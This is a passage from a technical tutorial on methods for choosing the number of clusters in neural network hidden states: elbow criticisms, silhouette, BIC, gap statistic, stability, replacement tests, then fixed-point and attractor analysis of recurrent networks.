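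A last hidden layer close to neural collapse is safe from this. The risk is larger in earlier layers and in networks like Yang and colleagues' rock classifier, where most of the variance was within the classes.

### Schubert's objections

Schubert asks researchers to stop using the elbow and reviewers to reject conclusions drawn from it. One objection is that the number of clusters and the SSE have different units, so an angle or a distance on the plot has no fixed meaning. Multiplying every activation by α multiplies the SSE by α² and can move the elbow, even though the clusters stay the same. For example, if the SSE per state is 1/k, the sharpest angle between neighbouring segments on unscaled axes is at k = 2. If every activation is ten times larger, the curve becomes 100/k and the sharpest angle is at k = 8.

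Schubert also points out that the square root of the SSE would be easier to interpret, as a typical distance from the centre. For the two groups of five collapsed classes, the square root of SSE/n falls from 4.95 to 2 at k = 2, and from 0.71 to 0 at k = 10. The corner at ten is now clearly visible, although the corner at two is still larger. Noise with variance 0.025 in 128 directions shrinks the last step from 0.71 to about 0.04.

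Another objection is that the answer depends on which values of k the analyst tries. Many automatic methods rescale the curve between its first and last points, and some then look for the point farthest below the straight line joining them. On a 1/k curve from 1 to k_max, the slope of that line is −1/k_max. The curve is farthest below it where its own slope, −1/k², is the same, which is at

k = √k_max

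For the same data, which contain no clusters, testing up to 9 clusters gives an elbow at 3, testing up to 25 gives one at 5, and testing up to 100 gives one at 10.

The elbow method also has no natural way to return k = 1, because a bend there would require a drop from k = 0, where the SSE is undefined. Many analysts also exclude k = 1 from the range they test. *Solar Wind Classifications at Mars using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) tests values from three to ten and adopts an elbow at six, so it could not have found one or two clusters.

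### What the automatic detectors found

Schubert tried several published detectors on five toy data sets, each with a small and a large upper limit on k. The limits were 10 and 25, except for the set with 25 groups, where they were 50 and 100. Every detector found the three well-separated groups in the easiest set. The table gives the results on the other four, with the answer for the smaller limit first.

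| Detector | What it looks for | 3 overlapping groups | 25 groups | Uniform data | One normal cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump method | Largest jump in SSE^(−d/2) | 3, 3 | 23, 23 | 4, 4 | 6, 21 |
| L-method | Best fit by two straight lines | 3, 4 | 7, 9 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Kneedle | Greatest distance from the diagonal after rescaling | 3, 5 | 8, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Curvature | Largest ratio of the drop before k to the drop after | 3, 3 | 38, 38 | 4, 4 | 3, 21 |
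| Pyclustering | An "elbow length" based on the ends of the curve | 3, 5 | 8, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Shi angles | Sharpest angle after rescaling | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |
| AutoElbow | Closeness to the lower left corner after rescaling | 3, 6 | 9, 11 | 4, 6 | 4, 7 |

All seven detectors correctly counted the three overlapping groups when the largest k tried was small. Raising that limit to 25 changed four of their answers, although describing three groups does not require the extra values of k. On the data with 25 groups, no detector returned the correct number. The jump method came closest with 23, and the curvature method returned 38. With k up to 100, Kneedle returned 10, which is also what the square-root formula gives for two-dimensional data with no clusters.

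Every entry in the last two columns should be 1. When k went up to 10, the detectors agreed on four groups in the uniform data, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation that the groups exist. They probably agreed because the region is square. Dividing a square into four smaller squares reduces the SSE to exactly a quarter of its one-cluster value, and adding a fifth cluster reduces it much less. The detectors all respond to the resulting bend in the curve.

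Five small examples cannot show how often the detectors fail in practice, and hidden states usually have far more than two dimensions. But each failure is easy to reproduce by calculation, and uniform or normal data are the simplest cases a method for counting groups should handle.

### Ratios of successive drops

Some versions of the elbow avoid part of this criticism. The ratio of two drops,

(SSE(k − 1) − SSE(k)) / (SSE(k) − SSE(k + 1))

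stays the same if all the activations double, and its value at one k does not depend on how far the plot extends. A longer range can still change the answer by adding candidates, as it did when the curvature method went from 3 to 21 on the normal cloud.

The best evidence for the elbow comes from Rykov, Cordeiro de Amorim and colleagues (2024), in *Inertia-Based Indices to Determine the Number of Clusters in K-Means*. They tested this ratio and two variants that compare the SSE two or three steps on either side of k. Their synthetic data had 2,500 points in 15 or 50 dimensions and 7, 15 or 21 Gaussian clusters, with varying overlap. They also used eleven real data sets and several published benchmarks. Their baseline was the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

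The silhouette did best overall on the synthetic data, but the two-step elbow was one of the more reliable methods based on the SSE. On eight of the eleven real data sets, the two-step elbow matched the known classes best twice and the silhouette four times. Every method failed on the other three. On benchmark data with very unequal clusters, the two-step elbow's average relative error in the number of clusters was 0.18, and the silhouette's was 0.28. The ordinary one-step ratio was less dependable and did badly on a simple benchmark with two Gaussian clusters.

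Rykov and colleagues were surprised that the indices based on the SSE often worked better with the average SSE over many starts than with the lowest, except when the clusters overlapped heavily. This goes against the usual advice to keep the best run, so trying both is reasonable. All their data had at least two known groups, so the results support using the elbow to choose the number of clusters when there are at least two, but do not address Schubert's point about data with only one.

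A ratio does not resolve the case of nested groups either, because the k with the highest ratio depends on the noise within the classes. For the two groups of five classes, the ratio at k = 2 is 20.5/0.5 = 41. If the classes have noise of variance v in each direction, splitting one of them removes 2nv/π, so the ratio at k = 10 is 0.5/(2v/π) ≈ 0.79/v. With v = 0.01 this is 79, so the highest ratio is at k = 10. With v = 0.025 it is 31, so the highest ratio is at k = 2, although the classes still barely overlap.

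Pérez-Reche's method, ElbowSig, does not assume there is one right k. It subtracts one from the ratio of drops and compares the result at each k with values from artificial data without clusters. Any k with an unusually sharp bend counts as significant, so nested groups can produce more than one answer. This comes close to the significance test Thorndike wanted. In one example, three Gaussian groups in two dimensions, two of them overlapping, gave a curve with no clear bend at three, but ElbowSig found both k = 2 and k = 3 significant.

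The comparison with artificial data prevents most false elbows. ElbowSig found no significant elbow in 78 of 100 sets of uniform points in two dimensions, and in 97 after a correction for testing many values of k. Using k-means on 100 sets with three Gaussian clusters in five dimensions, it detected k = 3 in 99 sets, but also k = 6 in 22.

The estimated number of clusters can depend on how the analyst generates the artificial data. On the Iris flowers, a standard data set with three species, k-means gave 2, 3 and 5 clusters when the artificial points filled a box along the original axes, but only 3 when the box followed the principal components. On genetic data from five human populations, with 258 dimensions, both boxes gave 4 and 9 clusters but not 5.

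### The elbow as a guide to compression

The strongest case for the elbow is that some users of k-means do not need a true number of groups. Schubert describes k-means as a way to approximate many points by a few centres. If there is reason to keep the number of centres small, it is sensible to stop when the next one brings little improvement. *Ensemble Method for Cluster Number Determination and Algorithm Selection in Unsupervised Learning* (2021) similarly describes the elbow as the point of diminishing returns in the information that the clusters provide.

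*The Elusive Nature of Roughness* (2026) uses the elbow method for this kind of trade-off. The study clustered data from a water supply network before calibrating the roughness values in a hydraulic model, and more clusters made the calibration slower. It tested k from 11 to 99, looked closely at the region around 45 because of computing time, and took four candidates forward instead of declaring one correct. Thorndike gave an older example, a dress manufacturer who has to decide how many sizes to make. That decision can have a good answer even if customers don't fall into natural groups.

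For such purposes, the elbow at two in the example of ten collapsed classes is reasonable. Two centres preserve 84 per cent of the variance and need one bit per state, while ten centres preserve all of it and need 3.3 bits. But if the output layer received only the nearer of the two centres, it could classify at most one class in each group correctly, so its accuracy would be at most 20 per cent.

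## Other ways to choose the number of clusters

Statisticians have proposed many criteria to replace the elbow plot. They define a good clustering in different ways, such as tight groups with wide gaps between them, a good fit to a simple probability model, or groups that reappear in a new sample. The criteria can therefore give different numbers of clusters for the same hidden states, and some can never give an answer of one. A more direct test for a trained network is to replace each hidden state with its cluster centre and check whether the predictions change.

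### Silhouette and variance ratio

For hidden state i, let a_i be the average distance to the other states in its cluster, and b_i the average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

A state's silhouette value is close to 1 if the state is deep inside a well-separated cluster, close to 0 if it is on a border between clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster than to its own. A state alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The analyst averages the values over all states for each number of clusters k and picks the k with the highest average.

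The variance ratio criterion, which Caliński and Harabasz introduced in 1974, needs only the SSE and the number of states n:

VRC(k) = [(SSE(1) − SSE(k))/(k − 1)] / [SSE(k)/(n − k)]

The chosen k is again the one with the highest value. The formula looks like the F-statistic for a difference between means, but Schubert warns against using it as a significance test, because k-means has already placed the centres to make the ratio large.

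When the toy classifier's six states are grouped into three clusters, the state (1, 0) is 1.41 from the other state in its cluster and on average 5.74 from the two states of class B, so its silhouette is 1 − 1.41/5.74 ≈ 0.75. The other five states have the same silhouette. The variance ratio is (128/2)/(3/3) = 64.

| k | SSE | Variance ratio | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 11.0 | 0.57 |
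| 3 | 3 | 64.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 43.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 32.5 | 0.25 |

The silhouette and the variance ratio both give three clusters. Both criteria assume that clusters are compact and roughly round. Neither can select k = 1, because the silhouette needs a second cluster for comparison and the variance ratio becomes 0/0.

In high dimensions, the silhouette shrinks even when the groups stay apart, because noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance. For the ten-class simplex in 128 dimensions, the average silhouette at k = 10 is 0.66 with noise variance 0.01, 0.25 with 0.1 and 0.07 with 0.5, although the classes hardly overlap even at 0.5. The common rule of thumb that values below 0.25 mean no real structure would therefore be wrong here. The average silhouette still peaks at k = 10, so it is more useful for comparing values of k than as an absolute measure of structure.

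### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats the clusters as a probability model and subtracts a penalty for every parameter. If the clusters are round Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, and cluster j contains n_j of the n states in d dimensions, then

BIC(k) = Σ_j n_j log(n_j/n) − (nd/2) log(2πe·SSE(k)/(nd)) − [k(d + 1)/2] log n

The first two terms are the log-likelihood. The last term is the penalty for k centres, k − 1 cluster proportions and one variance. The highest value is best in this form, though some software reverses the sign. Every term is defined at k = 1, so BIC can return one cluster.

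With 10,000 states in 128 dimensions, the penalty for each added cluster is 594. In the ten-class simplex, an eleventh cluster has to split a class in half. That improves the SSE term by about 320 but lowers the first term by 693, so BIC falls even without the penalty.

The weakness is the assumption of round clusters. If a class has variance λ along its longest axis and σ² is the average variance per dimension within clusters, cutting that class in half raises the log-likelihood when

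λ > π log(2) · σ² ≈ 2.2σ²

The gain from splitting a class grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so with enough states BIC splits any class more stretched than this. Real classes are often scattered much less evenly, and BIC may then keep rising with k well beyond the number of separate groups.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed the gap statistic in 2001 to compare the SSE curve with curves from data without clusters. The analyst generates B reference sets, runs k-means on each, and computes

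Gap(k) = average over b of log SSE_b(k) − log SSE(k)

where SSE_b is the SSE for reference set b. A large gap means that k clusters fit the hidden states better than they fit the reference data. One selection rule takes the k with the largest gap. The original rule allows for random variation in the reference data through the standard error s_k, which is the standard deviation of log SSE_b(k) times √(1 + 1/B). It returns the smallest k for which

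Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s_{k+1}

(Schubert's formula has Gap(k − 1) on the right-hand side, apparently a misprint.) Both rules can return one cluster if the analyst includes k = 1 among the candidates.

The gap statistic depends on the reference data. Common choices are uniform points in a box along either the original axes or the principal components, and the hidden states with each unit's activations shuffled. Shuffling removes the correlations between units along with any clusters, which can create a false gap. Suppose the states are a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the ten-class example. Splitting the cloud into ten clusters lowers log SSE by about 0.30. After shuffling, the variance is about 0.08 in every direction, and the best ten clusters lower log SSE by only 0.02. The gap therefore rises by 0.28 even though there is only one group. Because activations are usually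 correlated between units, a box along the principal components or a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance is a safer reference.

*Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (Feng and Zhuang, 2026) compares the two selection rules at 100 and 200 dimensions. Each simulated data set had 300 points in three clusters, whose centres differed in only six coordinates. The table gives the percentage of 100 data sets in which each rule selected three clusters. The last three distributions have heavier tails than the Gaussian.

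| Distribution | One standard error, 100 dimensions | Largest gap, 100 dimensions | One standard error, 200 dimensions | Largest gap, 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 93 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom | 100 | 97 | 89 | 84 |
| Laplace | 100 | 99 | 97 | 92 |
| Slash | 98 | 94 | 80 | 78 |

The one-standard-error rule did better than the largest-gap rule in all eight settings. For Gaussian clusters in 200 dimensions, the largest-gap rule returned too many clusters (four or five) in 59 of the 100 data sets. The one-standard-error rule returned too many (four or five) in 14 and too few (two) in 16.

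These rates may not carry over to k-means. Feng and Zhuang used their own mixture model, which estimates the correlations between coordinates, so their shuffled reference data are less of a problem for them. They also tested only k from two to five, so neither rule could choose k = 1. In the same simulations, plain k-means with the correct k = 3 assigned 88 per cent of points correctly for Gaussian clusters in 200 dimensions, but only 46 per cent for the t distribution, and no rule for choosing k can fix errors that occur at the correct k.

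### Stability under resampling

If clusters reflect real groups, a new sample from the same source should give similar clusters. To test this, the analyst draws two random subsamples, clusters each with the same k, and compares the results for the states that are in both. The instability is the share of pairs of these states that one clustering puts together and the other separates, averaged over many draws. The analyst picks the k with the lowest instability. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) lists other ways to resample, such as splitting the data in half or drawing with replacement.

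A single cluster is always perfectly stable, so this method has to exclude k = 1. The raw score also tends to fall as k grows. Two random divisions of the states into k equal groups disagree on a share 2(1/k)(1 − 1/k) of pairs, which is 50 per cent for k = 2, 18 per cent for k = 10 and 2 per cent for k = 100. *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (Haslbeck, 2016) corrects the score for cluster sizes and reports that this helps most at large k.

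Instability can also come from the algorithm. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of the theory, distinguishes an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution from the actual algorithm, which can stop at a local optimum. Running the algorithm from many starting points on every subsample reduces the variation caused by local optima.

A stable result may still have the wrong number of clusters. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* gives an example with one cluster on the left and two on the right, where clustering with k = 2 always joins the two on the right. Similarly, k-means with k = 2 cuts a single elongated cloud across the middle every time. A round cloud in many dimensions has no preferred direction for the cut, so its clusters change from one subsample to the next.

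### Ten classes in two arrangements

With 10,000 states and noise variance 0.01, all these criteria give ten clusters for the ten-class simplex, if the gap statistic uses a Gaussian reference with the same covariance. Stability works well here because the simplex is symmetric, so at k = 9 all 45 pairs of classes are equally good to merge and different subsamples merge different pairs.

In the elbow section's example with two groups of five classes and the same noise, the midpoint between two classes in the same group is five standard deviations from each mean, so there are still ten clear clusters. But the silhouette and the variance ratio both favor two over ten. The average silhouette is 0.46 at k = 2 and 0.15 at k = 10, and the variance ratio is nearly six times as high at two as at ten. Both criteria would return ten only if the noise variance were below about 0.0005. The one-standard-error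 gap rule also stops at two, because a third cluster lowers log SSE by only 0.03 in the states, compared with 0.16 in the Gaussian reference.

BIC selects ten clusters. Going from nine clusters to ten raises the log-likelihood by about 23,000, far more than the penalty of 594. Stability supports both two and ten, since those clusterings reappear in every subsample. For values in between, k-means can separate the classes in several equally good ways.

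### Results on Schubert's toy data

Schubert ran all of these criteria except stability on the same two-dimensional data sets as the elbow detectors. Each cell shows the number of clusters chosen with the smaller upper limit on k, then with the larger.

| Criterion | 3 overlapping groups | 25 groups | Uniform data | One normal cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 3, 3 | 21, 21 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
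| Variance ratio | 3, 3 | 25, 25 | 9, 20 | 4, 4 |
| BIC, original version | 3, 3 | 25, 100 | 9, 25 | 1, 1 |
| BIC, corrected version | 3, 3 | 25, 25 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gap statistic | 3, 3 | unstable | more than 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the corrected BIC chose the right number of clusters on every data set. The original version, from the X-means algorithm, appears to contain an error, and in two cases it returned the largest k allowed, so an analyst who uses BIC from a software package should check which formula it uses. The test also suits BIC, because two of its data sets have no clusters and BIC can return k = 1.

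The silhouette gave 21 clusters instead of 25 because it left touching groups joined. The variance ratio found all 25, but it cannot return fewer than two clusters, and it has no clear peak for the uniform data. If SSE(k) = SSE(1)/k, as for uniform data in two dimensions, the variance ratio equals n − k, which is almost flat when n is large, so small irregularities decide the maximum. Schubert notes that these answers can be recognized as poor from their scores, so plotting the whole curve helps.

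The gap statistic's failure on uniform data seems to contradict Pérez-Reche, who tested it on 100 uniform data sets in two dimensions. The one-standard-error rule returned one cluster for 99 of them, while the largest-gap rule did so for only 11. The choice of rule or the number of reference sets may explain the disagreement, since Schubert found the gap statistic unstable with the default sample sizes.

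### Testing each k with the elbow statistic

ElbowSig, Pérez-Reche's 2026 method from the elbow section, tests each k with a measure of how sharply the SSE curve bends there, the elbow statistic

δ_k = (SSE(k − 1) − SSE(k)) / (SSE(k) − SSE(k + 1)) − 1

The curvature detector in Schubert's tests uses the same formula, but without reference data. In ElbowSig, the p-value for k is the share of reference sets without clusters whose δ_k is at least as large as the data's. The analyst can test each k at the 5 per cent level, or apply a stricter correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries across all k.

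In the earlier example of three Gaussian groups, two of them overlapping, the silhouette gives two clusters and the variance ratio gives nine. With a box along the original axes as the reference, the one-standard-error gap rule gives one cluster and the largest-gap rule gives four. ElbowSig finds both k = 2 and k = 3 significant with that reference, but only k = 3 with a box along the principal components. After the stricter correction, no k is significant with either reference, so the evidence for three groups is weak.

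Pérez-Reche also ran the criteria on 100 simulated data sets of each kind, using hierarchical clustering. The table shows in how many sets each criterion found the true number of groups. For data without clusters, ElbowSig is correct if no k is significant.

| Data | ElbowSig | One-standard-error gap | Largest gap | Variance ratio | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 groups, 2 dimensions | 82 | 81 | 76 | 70 | 64 |
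| 3 overlapping groups, 5 dimensions | 77 | 69 | 81 | 50 | 43 |
| 5 groups, 20 dimensions | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | 72 | 100 | 45 | cannot return 1 | cannot return 1 |
| One normal cloud, 20 dimensions | 94 | 100 | 100 | cannot return 1 | cannot return 1 |

The comparison favours ElbowSig in the first three rows, because ElbowSig is scored as correct even when it also finds other values of k significant. In the first row, for example, it also found k = 2 significant in 28 sets. In the last two rows, the stricter correction raises its score to 91 and 100.

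For k-means on a round cloud, δ_k and its random variation both shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. In a layer with hundreds of units, even a tiny bend can be significant, so the analyst should report δ_k along with its p-value. For the two groups of five classes with noise variance 0.01, the bends at k = 2 and k = 10 are both far sharper than unstructured data would produce, so the method should find both levels.

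### Replacing each state by its cluster centre

None of these criteria uses the rest of the network. To include it, the analyst fits k centres to one set of hidden states. For each input in a second set, the analyst replaces the state h with its nearest centre c(h) and runs the remaining layers, g, from there. The score is

agreement(k) = share of inputs for which g(c(h)) and g(h) predict the same class

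The test returns the smallest k whose agreement is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the analyst sets beforehand.

In the toy classifier with three clusters, the centres have activation sums of 1, 9 and 17, and all six predictions stay the same. With two clusters, the states of classes B and C share a centre with sum 13, where the scores for B and C tie, so at most four of the six predictions stay the same. With one cluster, the centre has sum 9 and the network predicts B for every input. For the two groups of five classes, the test gives ten clusters, because k centres can produce at most k different predictions.

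Le, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used a similar test in *Supervised Encoding for Discrete Representation Learning*. They clustered the 128-unit final states of trained image classifiers and gave each cluster the most common label among its members, instead of running the output layer on the centres. They then chose the smallest k whose accuracy was within ε of the network's. On MNIST, which has ten digits, they needed about 100 clusters to reach 99 per cent test accuracy. Many of the extra clusters matched styles within a class, such as different ways of writing a 7. The smallest k can change a great deal with ε, so the full curve of agreement against k is more informative than a single value of k.

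In a recurrent network, the replacement has to happen at every time step, because a small error can change later states. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) did this with small trained networks, instead of k-means, that round the state to a discrete code. They inserted these into networks that choose actions in games and simple simulated tasks, and rounded both the memory and the processed observations. Performance usually stayed close to the original. In one task it fell when they rounded both, though rounding either alone had no effect, so the errors had accumulated. More training brought performance back to 98 per cent, but a count made after such training describes the altered network. In the video game Pong, three memory states were enough for perfect play after they merged equivalent states.

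When extracting an automaton, too small a k is worse than too large a k. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that extraction can never succeed if k is below the number of states in the smallest correct automaton, whereas a later step can merge redundant clusters. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), k-means with large k matched the true automaton states perfectly in 58 per cent of experiments. In the rest, some clusters spanned more than one true state. To allow for random variation, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) repeated the extraction 130 times per network and grammar, with k from 3 to 15, and measured how often the automaton was completely correct.

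### What the replacement test misses

Agreement on the predicted class ignores confidence. Suppose a two-class network has score differences from 0.5 to 5.5 within one cluster, and the centre has a difference of 3. The prediction is the same for every state, but probabilities that ranged from 62 to 99.6 per cent all become 95 per cent. A score based on the cross-entropy loss detects this. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one to test reconstructed activations in language models:

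(CE_mean − CE_replaced) / (CE_mean − CE_original)

Here CE_mean is the loss when the average state replaces every state, which is the case k = 1. A score of 1 means the replacement leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it is no better than the average state.

The test can also miss errors on unusual inputs. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, it can pass even if every prediction changes for a type of input that makes up 0.5 per cent of the data. K-means also assigns every state to a centre, however distant. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the same weakness in a more flexible model of activations, which may assign a rare input to the nearest component even if none fits. The analyst can check for this by measuring agreement separately for each class and for the states farthest from their centres.

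Passing the test also does not show that the states form separate groups. If the states are spread evenly along a line with the decision boundary in the middle, two centres preserve every prediction even though there is no gap. Nor does failing the test show that more centres are needed. In the earlier example of two elongated classes, k-means with k = 2 cuts across the long axis and puts both centres on the boundary between the classes, while one centre in each class would preserve nearly all the predictions. The smallest k at which k-means passes the test is therefore an upper limit on the number of centres needed to preserve the predictions.

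### A procedure and what to report

1. Choose the layer, the scaling and the range of k before looking at the results. Include k = 1 and values well above the number of classes.
2. Run k-means with many starts for each k, and repeat with different random seeds for the network.
3. Test for any clustering at all with the one-standard-error gap rule, using reference data that keep the covariance of the states. If it returns one, treat any larger count as a way to divide up a continuous spread unless other evidence supports it.
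4. Plot the silhouette, the variance ratio and BIC against k, and measure stability. Use ElbowSig if there may be groups within groups.
5. Run the replacement test on new inputs for every k that these criteria support, and for the values around it.
6. If several values of k remain, keep them all, and compare the clusters with the labels only at this point.

Steps 3 and 4 test whether the states form separate groups, while step 5 measures how many centres the rest of the network needs. If the results differ, the report should include both.

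Selective reporting can make a count look more certain than it is. McKinsey, Brink and Pearce (2026), in *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies*, clustered performance measurements of small programs and chose two clusters. They excluded BIC and another index from the comparison because neither had returned two for any data set. Among the four criteria they kept, two was the most common answer overall, but none gave two for the measurements from ordinary processors. They explained that they also chose two because the clusters were easy to interpret and using the same k made the data sets comparable. Those can be good reasons to use two clusters, but they are not evidence that the data contain two groups.

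Analysts should report the result of every criterion they tried, the range of k, the reference data and selection rule for the gap statistic, the number of starts, and the agreement curve with its tolerance. For the two groups of five classes, the report would list two coarse groups, ten finer groups, and the ten centres needed to preserve the predictions.

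## Testing whether a cluster is an attractor

Whether a cluster is an attractor depends on where hidden states move after a disturbance, and a cluster plot shows only where they lie. Even the number of clusters can differ from the number of attractors. Suppose a recurrent unit follows the rule h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t, starts at zero, and reads sequences of all +1s or all −1s. After ten steps, every state is within 0.002 of either 2 or −2, so a plot of these final states shows two tight clusters. If the input then drops to zero, the states in both clusters halve at every step and approach zero, which is the unit's only attractor without input. None of the plotted states is near it.

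While the input stays at +1, however, the value 2 is an attractor. A state moved from 2 to 1.6 goes to 1.8 and then to 1.9. Anyone who claims that a cluster is an attractor therefore has to specify the input.

A feedforward classifier has no such dynamics to test at inference. If later layers shrink a small displacement of a hidden state, the network is robust to that displacement, but the state has not returned to an attractor. Training can draw the states for a fixed set of inputs towards an arrangement such as neural collapse, which can be called an attractor of training, but that process ends when training ends.

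### Finding states that hardly move

With the input held at a constant x, a fixed point of a recurrent network's update rule F is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged, so h* = F(h*, x). The usual way to find such states comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. For a network that runs in discrete steps, it minimises

q(h) = ½‖h − F(h, x)‖²

The quantity q is half the squared distance that the hidden state h moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. The analyst keeps the weights fixed and adjusts h by gradient descent until q falls below a threshold such as 10⁻⁸. The search needs many starting points, usually hidden states that the network visited on test inputs.

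Running the network forward also leads to stable fixed points, but it would miss saddle points, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Saddles matter because they often lie on the border between two attractors. The search can also stop where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call this the ghost of a fixed point, and it can still slow passing states and funnel them into a common path.

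Most studies set the input to zero, which does not suit every task. When Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, a constant input specified the frequency, and the relevant fixed points existed only while that input was on. For text, a vector of zeros may not correspond to any word, so repeating the analysis with the average word vector is worthwhile.

### Eigenvalues and time constants

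Near a fixed point, a small displacement Δh changes almost linearly:

Δh_t ≈ J Δh_{t−1}, where J_ij = ∂F_i/∂h_j at the fixed point

Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. If all the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, every small displacement decays to zero and the fixed point is an attractor. If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below, the fixed point is a saddle.

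The eigenvalues also determine how long a displacement lasts. After t steps, its size has changed by a factor of |λ|^t. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1/|log|λ||

with the natural logarithm. For a shrinking displacement, τ is the number of steps until about 37 per cent remains.

| Magnitude of λ | Time constant, in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
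| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 37% |
| 1.01 | 100.5 | 110% | 270% |

The last two rows have nearly the same time constant, but one displacement shrinks and the other grows, so a report should also give the magnitude of λ.

The single-unit example h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}) has fixed points at 0.958, −0.958 and 0. The derivative at a fixed point is λ = 2(1 − h²), which is about 0.17 at the two outer points and 2 at zero. The outer points are therefore attractors with a time constant of about half a step, and zero is unstable. The rule h_t = h_{t−1} has λ = 1 everywhere.

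Linearisation cannot show whether a cluster is an attractor when an eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, because the curvature it ignores then determines whether the state returns. A measured value of 0.999 is nearly as inconclusive, so the analyst has to run the network itself.

### Disturbing a state

The direct test is to let a state settle under the chosen constant input, displace it, then keep running the network and measure the state's distance from its original resting point at every step. Repeating this with larger displacements shows how far the attraction reaches. In the tanh unit, a state moved from 0.958 to 0.1 returns to 0.958, while one moved to −0.1 ends at −0.958.

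An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states that end at it. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) measures the smallest displacement that carries a resting state into another attractor's basin. For the tanh unit, this threshold is 0.958. In a large network, random displacements make the threshold look too high. With 100 units, a random displacement of length 10 typically has a component of only about 1 along any given direction, so it may barely reach a border one unit away. The analyst should therefore also push states towards the saddles and the other cluster centres.

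These tests should be run in the full state space. Ceni and colleagues studied a network that stored two bits and found that it moved mostly within a few dimensions, but briefly used others to switch between memories. A cut-off on explained variance can discard those other dimensions.

A weaker test is to start from a visited state, remove the input and check whether the state stops changing. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, did this with networks that read reviews. The state's speed, relative to the length of the state vector, approached zero within a few steps. The states were therefore close to fixed points, but this does not show whether a displaced state returns to the same point or settles at a neighbouring one.

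### Networks with isolated attractors

Some networks have one attractor per stored state. Sussillo and Barak trained 1,000 recurrent units to hold three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Searching from 600 starting points, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions. To check what the saddles did, they varied the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. With stronger pulses, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it switched to the new attractor. A plot of this network's resting states would show eight clusters, each at one of the attractors the search found.

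Hopfield networks are the textbook example of a system with attractors. Each of N units is +1 or −1, and the weight matrix W is the sum of ξξᵀ over the stored patterns ξ. The network updates one unit at a time, setting unit i to the sign of Σ_j W_ij s_j. No update raises the energy −½sᵀWs, so the network always settles into a stable state. Suppose it stores only (1, 1, 1, −1). From (−1, 1, 1, −1), updating the first unit restores the pattern. The reversed pattern (−1, −1, −1, 1) is also stable, even though it was not stored.

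Stable states that were never stored are called spurious, and they become a serious problem when the network holds more than about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 35 patterns for 256 units. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) stored 2,000 patterns in a 256-unit network, using 100 noisy copies of each of 20 prototypes. None of the copies was stable, but the network can make the prototypes stable, so that one attractor represents 100 examples. The network also had spurious attractors, in numbers comparable to the stored patterns. Clustering the 2,000 patterns could at best recover the 20 groups and would not reveal the spurious attractors.

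### A line that stores the balance of evidence

A network that classifies text has to combine evidence from many words, and isolated attractors are poorly suited to this. Suppose an article contains five sports words and four business words, then a long neutral passage, then two more business words. Business words outnumber sports words six to five, so the correct answer is business. But if the state settled into a "sports" attractor during the neutral passage, the network would lose the information that sports led by only one word, and two more business words might not be enough to change its answer.

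The networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones avoid this problem. In one of them, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps), the search found about 500 near-fixed points spread along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve, negative words towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

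The eigenvalues explain how the position along the curve lasts. The slowest direction, which ran along the curve, had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review had about 175 words. A displacement along the curve therefore lasts to the end of the review, while one across it mostly dies out quickly. In a disturbance test, the state would return to the curve but not to its old place on it. The classifier depends on this because every informative word is a disturbance whose effect the state has to preserve.

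The linear approximation was good for a single step, with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated, and a network that used only the linearised updates classified much worse than the original. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this limitation by fitting polynomial models to the slow motion on low-dimensional attracting surfaces.

### Three classes on a triangle

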